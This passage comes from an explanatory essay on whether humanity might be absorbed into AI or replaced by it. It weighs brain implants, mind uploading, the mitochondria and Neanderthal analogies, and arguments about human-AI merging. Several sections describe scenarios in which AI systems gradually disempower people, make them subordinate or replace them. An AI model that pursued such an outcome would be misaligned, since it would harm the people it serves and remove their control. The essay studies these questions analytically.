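Ownership might not protect the owners either. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads, though they are a weaker example of gradual loss because Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him in 1649.

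Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of people gradually losing influence leave out this kind of conflict. They describe how each loss leads to another, but not how people would organise to stop it. He adds that people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expected to lose their jobs to AI might revolt long before it could replace them.

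His argument suggests that an unopposed decline is less likely, but it does not show that the resistance would succeed. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need their workers and rulers need their soldiers, so both would become less effective as machines took over the work.

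## What would it mean for humanity to be absorbed?

People who could no longer resist the machines might try to join them, as Hans Moravec expected some to do. Absorption could take three forms. People could connect their brains to computers, copy their minds into computers (*mind uploading*), or keep their ordinary bodies but live as dependent parts of a society that machines run. Different things would persist in each case.

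| | Connected brains | Copied minds | Dependent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Yes, at least at first | No | Yes |
| Genes | Yes, while people have children | Only as stored data | Yes |
| Memories | Yes | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Yes |
| Culture | Probably | Probably | In part |
| Control | Shared with the machine | Possible, for those who run the copies | Little or none |
| Different from replacement? | Yes, while the human part still does something | Only if a copy counts as a survivor | Yes, unless numbers dwindle to a remnant |

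The answers also depend on how many people take part. If ten thousand people uploaded themselves and everyone else died, the ten thousand would have been absorbed and the rest of humanity replaced.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the brain. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) reports that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's studies by November 2026, when US regulators allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental, and the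 trials listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are all for people with severe impairments of movement, speech or sight.

These devices can transform a paralysed person's life. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a participant in another trial who typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with 1.6% of the words wrong. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports the company's own figures, which include typing at up to 40 words a minute and one participant who controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.

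| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Best reported Neuralink cursor control | Just over 10 |
| Ordinary speech | About 39 |
| Fast network link between computers in a data centre | 400,000,000,000 |

At 10 bits per second, a person would need nearly 1,300 years to send what the network link carries in one second. Better hardware could narrow the gap slightly. Paradromics, a rival company, reports more than 200 bits per second in a benchmark of its implant, but this does not show how fast a person could communicate with it.

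The brain may be the tighter limit. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, a healthy person would gain little from an implant that sent out their decisions faster, because they would not make those decisions any faster. Each eye already sends the brain roughly 10 million bits of information per second.

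A closer union would need far more connections. Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain, and even if the number of electrodes doubled every two years, it would take more than 50 years to reach one per neuron. Each of the implant's threads also displaces brain tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out. In the patented approach, surgeons would instead lay neurons grown outside the body on the brain's surface. These neurons would grow into the brain, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and signal to them with light.

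### Copying a mind

Copying a mind would take more than imitating a person's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which matches the original's outputs, from an *emulation*, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If a relative asked it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it did not.

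To build an emulation, researchers would record a living brain's activity, map its wiring after death and make a working model from both. To map the wiring, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The largest complete map so far, by number of neurons, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives its size as more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 500,000 times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but experts had corrected only 104 of them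 when the map was first released, and the work took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting one whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

AI is reducing this labour. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent maps of zebrafish larvae. But at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

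It is much easier to run a model with as many neurons as a brain. One team has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons with 47.8 trillion connections on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the wiring from brain scans that could not show individual neurons, so the model contains nobody's memories. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes a similar project in Germany. In it, the physicist Thomas Nowotny also distinguishes simulating something the size of a brain from simulating the brain.

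The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that emulating a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva is three to eight years away and emulating a human is a few decades away. AI could bring these dates forward if it learned to correct brain maps without human help. It would help less with missing data, because no current method can record every neuron in a living human brain, and researchers do not yet know which details of a brain an emulation needs.

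Even a perfect emulation would leave open whether the original person had survived. If a future scanner did no damage, the person would walk out of the laboratory while the copy woke up in a computer, and few people in that position would agree to die because the copy had their memories. Present methods require a dead brain, so the original and the copy would never coexist, but the question remains. People who think a person is a pattern of memories and character can call uploading survival, while those who think a person is a living body have to call it replacement by a copy.

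### The bacteria that became mitochondria

In the third form of absorption, people keep their bodies but lose their independence. Something like this happened to the free-living bacteria that became *mitochondria*, the parts of a cell that release most of the energy in food. At least 1.5 billion years ago, one of these bacteria came to live inside a different kind of microbe, an archaeon, though biologists still disagree about how it got in.

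The bacterium's descendants gradually lost genes they no longer needed, and other genes moved into the host's DNA. Human mitochondria now have 37 genes of their own and rely on more than 1,000 proteins whose genes are in the cell's nucleus. They still divide inside the cell but cannot live or reproduce outside it.

Biologists call this a *major transition in individuality*, because two things that used to reproduce separately now reproduce as parts of a single whole. Similar transitions joined single cells into animals and some insects into colonies. After such a transition, natural selection acts mostly on the whole, and the parts lose much of their freedom.

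Mitochondria have been extremely successful in numbers, with hundreds in many human cells, but their position is not completely safe. In 2016 biologists reported that a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla had lost its mitochondria altogether. It gets its energy in another way, and genes it acquired from other bacteria have taken over the essential job its mitochondria used to do.

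### When would people and AI become one individual?

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, a paper in *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, asks whether people and AI could go through such a transition. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within a lineage. The bacterium was an outsider, but people made AI themselves. Rainey describes three routes:

1. **AI that lasts without reproducing.** Companies keep retraining and updating the same systems, which come to organise so much of life that people's success depends on working with them. This changes how humans evolve, but only the humans reproduce.
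2. **AI that reproduces separately.** Evolvable AI lineages form partnerships with people, as the bacterium did with the archaeon. The partners' interests may conflict, so each needs some way to punish or avoid cheats.
3. **AI that children inherit.** Every child receives a system derived from the ones their parents used, including its settings and what it has learned. The AI does not have to be in the child's DNA, as long as parents reliably pass it on.

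On the second and third routes, the pair could become one evolutionary individual if pairs met Lewontin's three conditions: pairs would have to differ from one another, new pairs would have to resemble the pairs they came from, and some kinds of pair would have to leave more descendant pairs than others.

Today's AI assistants do not meet the second condition. If a mother and her daughter both use the latest model from the same company, the daughter's assistant has inherited nothing from her mother's, and the next update will change both at once. Assistants would meet the condition if each family had its own, shaped by the decisions of several generations, and passed a copy to every child. If families with cautious assistants raised more children, cautious assistants would spread with them.

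This would be slow. In the earlier example of selection, a variant with a 5% advantage took 100 cycles to grow from 1% of the population to 57%. At 25 years per human generation, 100 cycles would take 2,500 years, and few technologies or laws stay the same for that long.

Companies could change faster. They compete and differ from one another, but they do not usually have offspring. Rainey suggests that they could reproduce if they stored their routines, knowledge and training methods in AI systems that they could copy. Each copy could recruit new staff and start a firm much like its parent, perhaps within weeks. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and people would probably keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines.

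Rainey calls the analysis speculative, but he draws a warning from mitochondria. The archaeon's side of the partnership became the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium came to supply its energy. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that started the process will end up in charge, so people could become an "essential but subordinate" part of something they created. "Essential" may be too hopeful, because most cells keep their mitochondria for lack of a good substitute, whereas a self-sufficient AI population could by definition manage without people.

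### What happened to the Neanderthals

Absorption and replacement can also happen together. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through the region. Before they disappeared, they had children with modern humans. People whose ancestors come from outside Africa get about 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. The average in African populations is about 0.3%, much of it from people who migrated back to Africa.

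Neanderthals are gone, along with their languages and way of life, but some of their DNA survives in people today. If 6.5 billion people each get 1.5% of their DNA from Neanderthals, the total is equivalent to the DNA of nearly 100 million Neanderthals, far more than were ever alive at once. A biologist who counted only copies of genes could call this a success. Selection removed much of the Neanderthal DNA from the mixed population, mostly within the first 100 generations or so, and long stretches of the modern human genome contain none. Some of the pieces that spread helped people fight infections.

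Neanderthal genes entered the modern human population without anyone planning it, because the two groups could have children together. The comparison with AI fails here, because a human genome and a file of model weights cannot combine through reproduction. Any mixed lineage of humans and AI would need implants, copied minds or inheritance rules that somebody had to design and maintain. Without them, AI could replace humanity without any biological absorption.

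Language models learn from what people have written, so human culture is the closest thing AI has to inherited DNA. Machines that replaced humanity might keep much of its mathematics, stories and jokes. People who care most about culture might find some comfort in that, but preserving culture would not keep any person alive.

### Would merging keep people competitive?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots will link human brains to computers in the 2030s and that people will have multiplied their intelligence millions of times by 2045. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Musk also expects humans and machines to become one. Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI. Advocates of merging reason that AI cannot leave humanity behind if the most capable minds on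 Earth are partly human.

Critics object that the human part would hold the combination back. Suppose a machine makes a decision in one second and its human partner takes ten seconds to approve it. The pair takes 11 times as long as the machine alone. If engineers make the machine 100 times faster, the pair still needs just over 10 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the machine alone. Competitors therefore gain more by leaving the person out as machines improve. The person also needs food, sleep and somewhere to live.

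In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, with grandmasters among their rivals. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner rarely has anything to add. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments on other tasks and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older AI systems and no implants, but a faster connection to the AI would not help much if the person's judgement was the weaker part.

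One reply is that people could set goals and leave the details to the machine. If the person approved only one decision in 10,000, the pair in the example would be 0.1% slower than the machine alone. But if the machine became 100 times faster, the person could approve only one decision in a million to keep the loss that small. Each increase in the machine's speed would leave the person less involved in its decisions.

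Kurzweil, by contrast, thinks a person is a pattern that can survive a change of material, much as people survive the replacement of most of their cells. On this view, nobody dies if the biological part becomes unimportant or eventually disappears, as long as the change is gradual and the pattern continues. But competition would favour keeping part of the pattern, such as a memory of one's grandmother, only if that part were useful or took almost no resources to store.

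Uploading would remove the slow biology, but at first it would be very expensive. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. That would take roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 modules, which draw about 7 megawatts, as much as 350,000 human brains. Better hardware would reduce the cost, but it would also make ordinary AI cheaper, and an AI built for a job does not have to reproduce every neuron of a person who could do it.

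Uploaded people could also edit themselves to become more efficient. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as disconnected from humanity and made very powerful by fast, self-modified thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2004 that uploads under competitive pressure might hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs until nothing conscious remained.

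The strongest reply is that governments could limit competition. They could require a person to have the final say in important decisions, or forbid companies to run systems without a person, and merged humans would then keep a role however slow they were. Such laws would face the same pressure from less scrupulous rivals as any other protection for people. If they held, they would protect people without implants just as well.
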